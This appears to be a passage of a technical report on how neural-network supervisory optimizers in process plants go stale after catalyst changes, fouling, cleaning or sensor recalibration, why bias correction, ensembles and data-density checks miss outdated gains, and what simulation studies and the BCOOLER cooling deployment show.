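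*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni et al., 2026) presents a related method for neural networks. The method injects a test signal, trains a network on the plant's response to it, and derives a plant model from that network and the known controller. For a linear plant and controller, it recovers the true dynamics, given enough data and a sufficiently varied signal. For nonlinear plants, some bias remains, but it shrinks with the square of the noise.

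This method needs a known controller, but for much of a plant's history the controller was a person. Operators do not follow a written formula, and the night shift may correct harder than the day shift. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes the similar point that what an engineer can infer about a heat exchanger depends on prior knowledge of the controller and on which inputs the engineer can disturb. Old records seldom include the reason for a setpoint change, so engineers who want a trustworthy gain will often need new tests.

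### Networks with fixed gain signs

Engineers usually know the sign of a gain even when the data obscure it. For example, they know that acid lowers pH. Hartman and colleagues build this knowledge into training. For each input-output pair, the modeller enters a minimum and a maximum gain, or only a sign. Training then minimises the ordinary prediction error plus a penalty for gains outside those bounds. It also applies the penalty at randomly generated points where the plant has never operated, which improves the network's shape beyond the data. Hartman had published the idea earlier in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000).

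When inputs move together in the data, different gains fit equally well, so bounding the gains does not raise the prediction error. With closed-loop data, the bounds exclude the gains that fit best, and the error normally rises. An engineering team that judges models by prediction error alone would therefore reject the bounded model, even though it is safer.

The constraint in the patent typically lets 10 to 20 per cent of the training points violate a bound by any amount, so that a few odd records do not distort the whole model. The location of those points matters to a hazard analyst because, if they cluster near a temperature limit, the network may satisfy its constraint and still have the wrong sign where a mistake is dangerous.

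Newer designs remove this loophole. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) restricts the weights so that the output can move in only one direction as each chosen input increases, across the whole input space. The same restriction limits the network's overall sensitivity. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes another way to guarantee a single direction, with more stable training. A fixed sign is a mistake where the true gain changes sign. For example, extra air helps a furnace up to a point, then only carries heat up the chimney. Hartman and colleagues found that allowing one change of sign is enough for the overwhelming majority of industrial processes, and they let the modeller set different gain bounds at each end of an input's range.

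Constraining the sign of the gain does not determine its size. Kriuk (2026) points out in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that a model which ignores an input satisfies any sign constraint on it, because its gain for that input is zero. In the quiet plant above, the best fit that respects a positive sign is a gain of zero. The model no longer predicts that more heating cools the plant, but it now predicts that more heating has no effect, so an optimizer using it has no reason to limit heating. Requiring a gain of at least 1.5 would produce an estimate of 1.5, but that number would come from the engineer, not from the data.

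Networks can make this error without any constraint. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) compared models of room temperature in a building. Two common kinds of network fitted the data very well without accounting for heating and cooling, because outside conditions alone predicted the temperature closely enough. BCOOLER's developers found a similar fault on real cooling systems. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) addresses the error with a network whose design guarantees that the predicted temperature drops when the heating stops.

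Kriuk's experiment on wildfire severity suggests why such faults escape notice. Location alone gave 92.9 per cent of the full model's score, so the model lost little by misusing the weather data. Similarly, a plant network that receives the last hour's temperatures can predict the next temperature well without learning how the setpoint affects it.

### How a correct model goes stale

Even if the engineers avoid all these problems and the optimizer's gains are right on the day they install it, the plant will change afterward. The changes that matter most fall into five classes, which differ in how fast they happen and what evidence they leave for an analyst.

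| Change | Usual effect on the model | Where people note it |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and fouling | Gains drift over weeks or months | Often nowhere until an inspection |
| Cleaning or replacement | Gains jump within a shift | Maintenance log |
| New feed or catalyst | Levels and gains both shift | Laboratory and purchasing records |
| Retuned lower loop | The plant settles at the same value by a different path | Control engineers' change log |
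| Recalibrated sensor | The same number means a different condition | Instrument workshop's records |

Most of these changes leave a dated entry in some log, but the optimizer does not receive those entries unless someone connects the log to it. In STPA's terms, an optimizer without that connection is a controller with missing feedback.

Maintenance can make an optimizer's model wrong in a more dangerous way than neglect does. As a heat exchanger fouls, its valve has less effect than the model predicts, so the optimizer's corrections are too weak and the plant responds slowly. Suppose engineers retrain the network while the exchanger is fouled, and a crew then cleans it, multiplying the valve's gain by 2.5. The valve now has more effect than the model predicts, so the corrections are too strong. An error that large made the steam-valve controller in the opening section unstable.

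Correcting a sensor can also make a good model wrong. Suppose an inlet thermometer read 5 °C too high throughout the training period. A setpoint of 360 °C then gave a true inlet temperature of 355 °C, and the network learned to associate that setpoint with the downstream temperatures that 355 °C produces. After a technician fixes the thermometer, the control loop delivers a true 360 °C at the same setpoint. If each extra degree at the inlet raises the downstream temperature by 1.5 °C, the downstream equipment now runs 7.5 °C hotter than the model predicts.

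The effect of retuning is easier to miss, because a loop with an integral term still eventually reaches its setpoint. More aggressive tuning might make it overshoot first, so that an 8-degree rise briefly becomes 10. A model that predicts only settled values cannot represent this overshoot.

The choice of safeguards depends on whether a change gives the optimizer unfamiliar readings or alters the consequences of familiar ones. Machine-learning researchers call the first *covariate shift* and the second *concept drift*. For example, a feed much heavier than any in the records gives the network unfamiliar inputs if a density meter measures it. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) caution in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that data-driven models may not be valid far beyond their training conditions, and that correcting a physics-based model with a data-driven one may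 bring no benefit when conditions differ drastically. But engineers can at least detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing current readings with the training records.

That comparison finds nothing when the readings look ordinary and only their consequences have changed, as would happen with the heavy feed if the plant had no density meter. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Such movement was a fair sign of theft on land, but every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The devices correctly detected the movement they were designed to detect, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

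### A reactor with a new catalyst

In a hypothetical reactor, feed gas heats up as it reacts in a bed of catalyst. The optimizer writes the setpoint for the gas's inlet temperature. A hotter inlet gives more product, but the hottest point in the bed, the peak, must stay below 450 °C to protect the catalyst and prevent a runaway reaction. The optimizer's neural network has learned from years of reliable records that each degree added at the inlet raises the peak by 1.5 degrees.

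During a shutdown, the staff load a more active catalyst. They restart cautiously with the inlet at 350 °C, and the peak settles at 435. The optimizer keeps a margin of 3 degrees below the limit, so it aims for 447 and calculates the largest rise it may order:

(450 − 3 − 435) / 1.5 = 8 °C

The optimizer raises the inlet setpoint to 358. With the new catalyst, each degree at the inlet adds 2.5 degrees to the peak, so the peak climbs by 20 degrees to 455. The inlet could have risen by at most 4.8 degrees while keeping the margin. The only error was the optimizer's outdated gain. The sensors were accurate, and the optimizer's state estimate and arithmetic were correct.

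### Why the usual monitors stay quiet

Hartman and colleagues describe the typical way of coping with a changed plant, giving outside temperature and the build-up of slag as examples of what changes it. The software compares the model's prediction with the measured output and adds the difference, or *bias*, to later predictions. In the reactor, the old model predicts a peak of 420 at an inlet of 350. The measured peak is 435, so the software adds 15. For any inlet setpoint *u*, the corrected prediction and the true peak are now

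predicted peak = 435 + 1.5 × (*u* − 350)

true peak = 435 + 2.5 × (*u* − 350)

The corrected model and the reactor agree exactly at 350, where the reactor is operating, and they would agree there whatever the true gain was. The error equals the size of the move, so it is zero until the optimizer acts and 8 degrees afterwards. To an engineer who watches the corrected error, the model looks accurate.

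A 15-degree correction is large enough to be a clue. But suppose the old catalyst also ran 15 degrees hotter than predicted whenever the feed was rich, with the gain still at 1.5. The operators would then have seen this offset before, when it was harmless.

Offset correction eventually brings the peak back to its target of 447. Each settled correction multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − 2.5/1.5, or about −0.67, so the peak goes from 455 to 441.7, then to 450.6, then to 444.6, and so on. The peak exceeds the limit at both 455 and 450.6, and exceeding it the first time could destroy the catalyst.

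Small steps make offset correction much safer. If the optimizer may raise the inlet by at most 2 degrees at a time and waits for the bed to settle, the peak goes to 440, 445 and 448.3 before the optimizer backs off, and it never reaches 450. The waiting is essential because, as Hartman and colleagues note, the measured values have to settle before the bias can be determined. If the software recalculates too early, the model predicts 438 after the first step while the peak still reads 435. The software then treats the reactor as cooler than expected, reduces its correction, and again calculates that there is room for 8 more degrees. Models that include the plant's timing can avoid this error, as long as the timing has not changed too.

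Ensemble spread doesn't reveal the error either. Suppose five networks trained on the old records have learned gains between 1.46 and 1.54. For the 8-degree move, they predict peaks between 446.7 and 447.3 degrees. The predictions differ by at most 0.6 degrees, but all of them are wrong by about 8. The spread reflects uncertainty about the old gain, which is small because the old records determine that gain very precisely.

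The closed-loop error described earlier goes undetected in the same way. With 10,000 independent records from the quiet plant, the estimate of −0.73 has a standard error below 0.01. Networks trained on those records would probably agree closely, and more such records would only make them agree more closely on the wrong answer.

A data-density check tests whether the present combination of readings and commands resembles the training records. An inlet temperature of 350 with a peak of 435 was common on rich-feed days, and 358 is an ordinary setpoint, so the check passes. If the network does not receive the feed's composition, ordinary feed over the new catalyst gives it the same inputs as rich feed over the old one. No calculation on those inputs can separate the two cases without another measurement or a control move to see how the plant responds.

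### What retraining, test moves and margins can do

After installing an optimizer, plants retrain its model, run tests and keep margins. Each of these measures would help in the reactor, but each has a limit that an analyst can quantify.

Retraining needs records from after the change, and at first there are few. If engineers add one week of hourly data to a year of old data and weight all hours equally, the learned gain moves only from 1.5 to about 1.52. If they use the new week alone, they have 168 records from a period when cautious operators probably moved the inlet very little, and so little movement can reverse the sign of the learned gain. The problem continues after the optimizer takes over, because its setpoints respond to the readings, and that feedback is then in the data for its next retraining.

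Adding an input to the model may help more than adding records. Meroi and colleagues let a measured "context", such as a robot's payload, alter the model's response, and in their simulations a single model handled conditions that were absent from its training data. In the reactor, the context could be a laboratory measurement of catalyst activity. Someone would have to take that measurement, and it would have to vary enough in the training records for the network to learn its effect.

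Engineers can measure the gain directly with test moves, but small moves take time. Suppose the settled peak varies by about 2 degrees from one reading to the next for unrelated reasons. A 1-degree rise at the inlet should raise the peak by 1.5 degrees under the old gain and 2.5 under the new one. The engineers need about 32 before-and-after comparisons to distinguish the two at two standard errors. With 3-degree moves they need only four, but under the new gain each move raises the peak by 7.5 degrees, which is acceptable at 435 but dangerous at 445. Gains in such reactors also tend to grow as the bed gets hotter, so a test at a safe temperature may understate the gain near the limit. Shardt and Huang add that large or random test signals can cause "angst amongst the operators".

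A wider margin would also have prevented the accident. With the stale gain and a starting peak of 435, a margin of 6 degrees instead of 3 would have stopped the peak at exactly 450. From a peak of 420, the optimizer would order a bigger rise, and the margin would have to be 12. A fixed margin protects against a wrong gain only for moves up to a certain size, which is a good reason to limit the size of moves as well.

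Another option is to have the optimizer assume the highest plausible gain when it raises the inlet temperature and the lowest when it lowers it. If it assumes 2.5 for a rise, it raises the inlet by 4.8 degrees, and the peak reaches 447 with the new catalyst. With the old catalyst the peak reaches only 442.2, but offset correction then lets the optimizer approach 447 in further steps, so the plant loses some time but little production. Assuming 2.5 when lowering the temperature is dangerous. If the peak is at 455 and the true gain is 1.5, the optimizer cuts the inlet by only 3.2 degrees, which leaves the peak at 450.2, still over the limit.

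Engineers can also calculate margins automatically. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that trains a controller in simulation and tightens its limits by amounts called backoffs. The method runs the simulated process many times with random variations, counts how often it breaks a limit, and adjusts the backoffs until violations are rare enough. The guarantee covers only the variations that engineers chose to simulate. If the simulated gains range from 1.3 to 1.7, the backoffs will suit a reactor within that range, but they will not have been tested at 2.5.

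## Experiments on networks and on altered simulated plants

The hypothetical reactor with the new catalyst shows how an optimizer could predict well, pass its monitoring checks and still command an unsafe setpoint, but it does not show that trained networks behave this way. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to whether they do. In one, researchers examine a trained network for signs that it represents the process behind its data. In the other, they train a controller on a simulated plant, alter the plant and measure what happens. All the plant results below come from simulations, even where the simulator copies a real facility.

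### Probes and interventions

A network turns its inputs into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers that a researcher fits to some known quantity. For a plant optimizer, the quantity might be the fouling in a heat exchanger, which inspectors have measured separately. The probe's score is

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the quantity's squared deviations from its average)

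A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high probe score means that the fouling can be estimated from the activations, but the network may not use that information. If fouling always built up over the summer, the probe might be tracking the outdoor temperature, which the optimizer already receives as an input.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers keep the inputs fixed, shift the activations until the probe classifies the exchanger as "clean" instead of "fouled", and check whether the network's output changes as it would for a clean exchanger. This is better evidence than a probe score, although the shifted activations may be a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

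Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), on a network trained only on the move lists of Othello games. Their probes recovered the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recounts later work by Nanda and colleagues, in which probes gave different results when the researcher's description of the board depended on whose turn it was. A probe may therefore miss a fact that the network represents because the researcher has described that fact in the wrong form.

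A more basic limit for an STPA analyst is that researchers can fit a probe only to a quantity that varies between examples. If a gain stayed at 1.5 throughout the plant's history, they cannot fit a probe to it, however strongly the weights encode it. Probes therefore suit beliefs about the plant's state much better than beliefs about its dynamics.

An experiment on taxi routes showed that a network can perform well with a badly wrong model of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The networks nearly always produced valid routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those routes contained nonexistent streets, and the networks performed worse when they were forced to take detours. In a plant, an operator's override can similarly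 force an optimizer off its chosen course.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million of these simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

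To see whether the network had learned anything like the force law, they trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. A simple method that looked up the two most similar true states did well with the same sample, so the sample was not too small.

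The researchers then fine-tuned the network on thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of test systems, and three of the five left out distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*)), where *m* is one of the masses.

In a broader test, the researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the planets' true state. If the network had organised its knowledge around masses, relative positions and velocities, each copy should have given similar answers for systems in which those quantities were similar. The copies often gave different answers for very similar states, and often failed to distinguish between states that were very different.

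The experiment shows that what the network had learned about orbits was of little help with forces, although a sound model of the dynamics should have helped. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the experiment can't entirely rule out that the nonsense came from the extra training rather than from what the network had learned before.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such networks keep enough information for their training task and merge states, here board positions, that the task does not require them to distinguish.

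A plant network could likewise fail to distinguish a clean heat exchanger from a fouled one. In mild weather, both have spare cooling capacity and produce nearly the same next readings, so a network trained mostly on mild-weather data could merge the two conditions with almost no loss of accuracy. On a hot day, however, only the clean exchanger can handle a higher feed rate.

### A better predictor without the force law

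In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had encoded positions. Each coordinate was represented as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues probed the published network for the coordinates, they got an R² of only about 0.86. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors.

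These changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not favour the force law. Its internal model depended on how much history it received:

| Past positions the network could use | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 32 per cent of the force's normal spread, compared with 3 per cent at 0.999. The network had to work out the force when it was given two positions, but with a long history it could in effect fit an ellipse to the past points and continue the curve.

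The networks with a long history also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. As with the quiet plant's records, an engineer who chose a network by its prediction error would choose one with a long history, which represents the force less accurately.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would work better in situations unlike its training data. This may be true for an unfamiliar orbit, but not necessarily for a changed plant, because their simulations all used the same gravitational strength and a network that computes the force has that constant in its weights. If the sun became heavier, the network would keep computing the old force, much as the reactor's optimizer applied the old gain. A network given 100 past positions would at least have evidence of the change in its inputs.

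For the same reason, shortening the history is a doubtful remedy for plants. Two successive sets of readings seldom determine how a plant will respond, though two successive positions do determine how a single planet will move.

The orbit experiments involve no commands, so they can't show what a network learns about the effects of its own actions. They also don't show how common such faults are in plant networks, which are usually much smaller and receive continuous readings. But the data were plentiful and free from the feedback that distorts plant records, so better records alone would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

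### Choosing what to change in a simulated plant

Many tests of learned controllers leave the plant unchanged. *HOFLON* (2025), for example, presents a controller for starting up a polymerization reactor and tests it in 100 simulated start-ups with the same operating range, starting conditions and measurement noise as the training data. Such a test can expose poor training but not an outdated process model.

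Testing a controller on a changed plant requires a simulator that stays accurate when the plant runs badly. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) makes this a design requirement, because a controller that learns by trial will try settings outside normal operation and must learn from their poor results. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a physics-based simulator of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Users describe the pumps, heat exchangers and cooling towers in a configuration file, so they could alter one after training a controller.

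The choice of simulated fault also matters. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), language models propose new setpoints after a fault in a simulated stirred-tank reactor. One fault holds the cooling valve nearly closed, which limits cooling as fouling would. With real fouling, however, the control loop would open the valve wide and the reactor would still be too hot. A controller that recognised the simulated fault from the valve's position might therefore miss the real one.

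Some tests should also reward a controller for doing nothing. Otherwise, a controller that cut production at every disturbance could get full marks. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) builds 13 scenarios on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark in control research. In five of them, the ordinary control loops keep the plant within its limits, and the correct response is to leave it alone. One of the five is the loss of a feed at normal production, but the paper classes the same loss at maximum production as a safety gap.

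### Violations when parameters vary

Pan and colleagues give unusually clear figures on broken limits. They tested their method of automatic backoffs on a simulated batch reactor that had to stay below 420 K and within a maximum volume. Three of the reactor's parameters varied at random from run to run. They compared their method with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly calculates the best commands from an explicit model. That model used only the parameters' nominal values.

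| Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Product (mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, without backoffs | 44% | 680 |
| Learned, with backoffs | 9% | 532 |
| Model predictive control, nominal parameters | 66% | 714 |

Operation is most productive right at the temperature limit. A controller that operates there based on average parameters crosses the limit whenever the true parameters are slightly unfavourable. The conventional controller broke the limits most often, so this weakness is not unique to neural networks.

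The backoffs reduced the amount of product by 22 per cent, and violations still occurred in 9 per cent of runs because Pan and colleagues had set the target violation rate at 10 per cent. That rate is far too high for a limit that prevents a runaway reaction. In their other example, a tank of cyanobacteria, backoffs cut violations from 82 per cent to 1 per cent and reduced the amount of product by about 2 per cent. Neither test used parameters outside the range for which the backoffs were tuned.

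*Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test closer to wear in service, using a simulated hydroelectric station that stores energy by pumping water uphill. Without retraining any controller, the researchers scaled the severity of the assumed degradation from 0.7 to 1.3 times its nominal value. Under stressful operation, the learned controller's mean absolute error grew by at most 3.15 per cent, compared with 11.58 per cent for a conventional controller. Learned controllers are therefore not always more fragile than conventional ones. But the scaling applied to penalties for inefficient operation, which is a milder test than changing how the pump responds.

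### Fine-tuning after a change

Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, changed the plant and let the controller keep learning. *Self-optimizing control* avoids recalculating the best setpoint after every disturbance. Its designers look for a combination of measurements whose best value stays the same, and an ordinary control loop holds that combination constant. Here a network maps the temperatures of a stirred-tank reactor and its cooling jacket to a valve opening, and the loop keeps the valve at that opening.

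The researchers trained the network on a physics-based simulation with a randomly varying feed temperature. The reward penalised valve opening and any deviation of the reactant's concentration from its target. On the unchanged reactor, the network averaged a reward of −0.84, compared with −0.90 for an earlier self-optimizing method and −3.23 for a fixed setpoint calculated in advance.

They then reduced the reactor's volume from 7.08 to 6.90 cubic metres and compared fine-tuning the trained network with training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning did better, as expected, because the trained network was already nearly right. The volume changed by only 2.5 per cent, which shortened the average time material spends in the reactor from 944 to 920 seconds. By comparison, the new catalyst in the hypothetical reactor raised the gain by two-thirds.

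Zhuo and colleagues conclude that engineers can safely fine-tune the controller online, but the experiment hardly tests safety. The reward includes no temperature limit, and they report the comparison as learning curves, without a count of violations or a recovery time. They also leave concentration out of the network's inputs because it is hard to measure in real time, yet the reward used for fine-tuning depends on it. On a real reactor, the controller might have to wait for laboratory results before it could learn from a control move.

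Fine-tuning also requires an informative reward. If the reward penalises temperature only above the limit, the controller gets no signal that the limit is near until the temperature has crossed it. A penalty that starts below the limit would help, but it would reduce production somewhat.

### Regenerating the policy with DCoPilot

In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid learning on the live plant. Their system controls cooling in data centers, where operators keep adding servers and customers' temperature limits change. A language model first writes a reward function that covers a range of server loads and limits. The researchers train separate policies at sampled points in that range, then train a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights, to reproduce those policies. When the servers or limits change, someone supplies the new values and the hypernetwork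 immediately produces a new policy.

In a simulated 40-day run, the temperature limits changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. The researchers measured violations as the average number of degrees outside the permitted band. DCoPilot's violations stayed below 0.1 °C throughout. The comparison controller kept running its old policy while a new one trained for ten days, and its violations reached 4 °C. Its violations rose sharply after both changes, although only the second altered the plant. The first made the controller's objective out of date but did not make its model of the plant less accurate.

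The comparison makes the advantage of generating policies over retraining them look larger than it is. Li and colleagues report that training policies for eight conditions in their simulator took about eight minutes. If the comparison controller had retrained in that simulator, it would not have needed ten days on the live system.

Simpler PID controllers written by a language model stayed within limits surprisingly well, averaging 0.05 to 0.36 °C outside the band across five groups of tasks, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 °C for DCoPilot. In one server room, however, the facility used 1.75 units of energy for each unit that reached the computers with the PID controllers, compared with 1.63 with DCoPilot. Feedback can hold a temperature without an accurate model, but saving energy depends more on having one.

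The most useful comparison for plant engineers is between the hypernetwork and an ordinary policy that receives the server load and limits as extra inputs, which is the obvious way to inform a controller of a change. On conditions between those in the training data, the ordinary policy had an average temperature error of 1.22 °C, compared with 0.31 °C for the hypernetwork. Adding an input for catalyst activity might likewise be less effective than it sounds, though one simulated server room is weak evidence for that.

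In STPA's terms, DCoPilot lets feedback update part of the controller's belief about the dynamics. This works only for changes that engineers anticipated, can express as a number, and included in the training range. Li and colleagues say the system does not handle changes in the facility's layout and offers no worst-case guarantee in service. An unmeasured change, such as a slowly blocking filter, would not change the inputs, so the hypernetwork would generate the old policy again.

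The simulated data center is a set of networks trained on operating records. If those records gave a false gain for some cooling unit, DCoPilot's policies would learn that gain in training and then pass a test that contained the same error.

### Checking commands in DCVerse

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) check each command on a *digital twin* before it is carried out. The twin is a simulation that they update with fresh sensor data to match a particular facility. Several learned policies propose commands, the twin predicts the results, and the software replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. A human expert may then review the choice.

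Researchers calibrated a digital twin of a real data center until its average errors on six main quantities were between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent. In the twin, the best policy used 4.09 per cent less energy than conventional rules and never left the permitted ranges of temperature and humidity. These results are not from the live facility, and the researchers did not test a changed plant. The twin's error for total cooling power was 1.86 per cent, nearly half the size of the saving, though some of that error would affect the policy and the conventional rules equally and cancel out in the comparison.

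Zhang and colleagues support the method with a bound from earlier research on how far a policy's performance in a model can differ from its performance in reality. One term depends on *α*, the largest difference between the model's and the plant's transition probabilities over all states and commands. As a share of the largest possible total reward, that term is

2 × *γ* × *α* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* sets how much the controller values later rewards. With *γ* at 0.99, a common choice, an *α* of only 0.001 allows a gap of about 20 per cent. At 0.005, the gap could be almost as large as the total reward, and the bound promises very little.

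Zhang and colleagues argue that *α* shrinks as the twin receives more data. But *α* is a maximum over every state and command, including those that never occur in the plant. Routine operation provides no data on them, so it can't be relied on to reduce *α*.

In the hypothetical reactor, a twin with the old gain would make the same error as the optimizer and approve the unsafe setpoint. The check would catch an overly risky policy or a fault in the search, but to catch an outdated gain, the twin needs evidence that the optimizer lacks, such as a recent test move or a laboratory measurement of the catalyst.

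## Learned optimizers observed on running plants

Reports from running plants are a better guide than simulator studies to which changes occur and how people find out about them. In a simulator, researchers choose each change and know when they made it, but heat exchangers foul and technicians recalibrate sensors as part of a real plant's normal operation. Three deployments have detailed reports: BCOOLER in two commercial cooling systems, a controller in a Chinese data center, and DeepThermal in four coal-fired power stations. Only BCOOLER is strictly a learned supervisory optimizer. The data center controller moves fans and valves itself, and DeepThermal advises operators, who decide whether to act.

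### How BCOOLER chose its commands

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, chillers cool water for the air conditioning, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules for choosing setpoints and switching equipment on and off.

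Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 commands, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Its software generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of these values, and ten neural networks evaluated each one. Each network took the 50 measurements and 12 commands as inputs and made 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's energy use. Each of the other 24 was the highest or lowest value a particular measurement would reach, so that the software could compare it with a limit.

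The ten networks formed an ensemble, and the software used its spread as a safety margin. For an upper limit, it kept a candidate only if

average prediction + ensemble spread ≤ limit

With a limit of 45 °F, the software would reject a candidate with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.5 °F. It usually sent the passing candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for spread. In 5 per cent of cases it instead tried a promising candidate that the networks disagreed about, to gather new data. If no candidate passed, the old controller took over.

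Most of BCOOLER's model of the plant's dynamics was in its networks' weights, as in any optimizer that searches over a learned predictor, but some of it was in ordinary code. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote rules by hand for how many chillers to run. Such rules assume that a given number of chillers can remove a certain amount of heat. If a chiller lost capacity, the team's daily retraining of the networks would not correct the rules.

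### Networks that ignored the commands

The team began with less than a year of records from the old controller. Its rules were deterministic, and many of its commands never changed during that period. Networks trained on these records often made predictions that depended only on the measurements, not on the commands.

Their predictions were still accurate. A setpoint that never moves cannot account for changes in energy use, and one that follows the measurements by a fixed rule gives a network no information beyond those measurements. This is an extreme case of the closed-loop problem derived earlier, because there are almost no deliberate setpoint changes from which to estimate a gain.

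Such a network makes the search pointless because it predicts nearly the same energy use for all 100,000 candidates. It also disables the safety check, which passes or rejects every candidate if they all have the same predicted peak temperature.

The engineers could not detect the fault from prediction error, so they tested the networks' sensitivity to each command. In one test, they took a record with a chiller setpoint of 42 °F, changed only the setpoint by half a degree in each direction, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. In another, they switched a record from two chillers to one. The early networks did not respond to such changes at all.

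The expected answers came from cooling experts and the plant's history. For example, the records showed that in similar weather two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts.) The team collected a few dozen such relationships and averaged the networks' errors on them into a single score. They relied on that score more than on prediction error when deciding whether to put a new model into service.

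To improve the score, the engineers cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. With fewer measurements, the networks had to use the commands. The team accepted that prediction error sometimes rose as a result. Hartman and colleagues' gain constraints involve the same trade-off, which this team made on a working plant.

Engineers worked out each test's expected answer for the plant as it was at the time, so the answer can become wrong when the plant changes. After a crew cleans a chiller, for example, an outdated network could still pass while one that had correctly learned the chiller's new response failed. The expected answers therefore need a review date or a link to the maintenance log, just as the networks do.

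### Training on its own exploration

Even with fewer inputs, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. These pumps, which carry heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, use a lot of power. The team then discarded the old controller's records, about ten times as much data as it kept, and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was exploring and controlling the plant.

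Luo and colleagues suggest that the old controller's fixed rules had tied the pumps so closely to other conditions that no network could separate their effects. This explanation agrees with the theory, but the trial does not prove it. The team did not have time to compare the two training sets properly, which would have meant running two versions of BCOOLER side by side through a wide range of weather.

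At one decision every five minutes, 5 per cent of decisions is only about 14 exploratory commands a day. The remaining commands also varied more than the old controller's had, but they were responses to the measurements, so the feedback problem was only reduced.

Exploration can also miss conditions that build up slowly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop whose customers came to expect discounts after seeing many, and tried to rank six pricing policies from past records alone. The estimated ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true one when the records came from purely random discounts, and 0.70 when they came from a mixture of seven earlier policies. Random discounts kept customers' expectations in a middle range, but under the best policy, which offered no discounts, expectations were outside that range three-quarters of the time.

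A building's walls and contents store heat, so its response depends partly on how the plant was run earlier. Occasional five-minute experiments can show the immediate effect of running one more pump, but they may not show what happens after three days of running the plant differently. The team may have lost some examples of these longer-term effects when it discarded the old records.

### What changed during BCOOLER's service

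Luo and colleagues report every class of change described earlier except a new feed. Chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up, and their efficiency jumps when someone cleans them. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. During the trials, engineers several times modified the software that turned BCOOLER's commands into signals to the equipment.

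The team retrained daily on all the data gathered up to that day. After a cleaning, the older records could outnumber the new ones for weeks, so daily retraining might not correct an outdated model quickly. The reactor with the new catalyst had the same problem.

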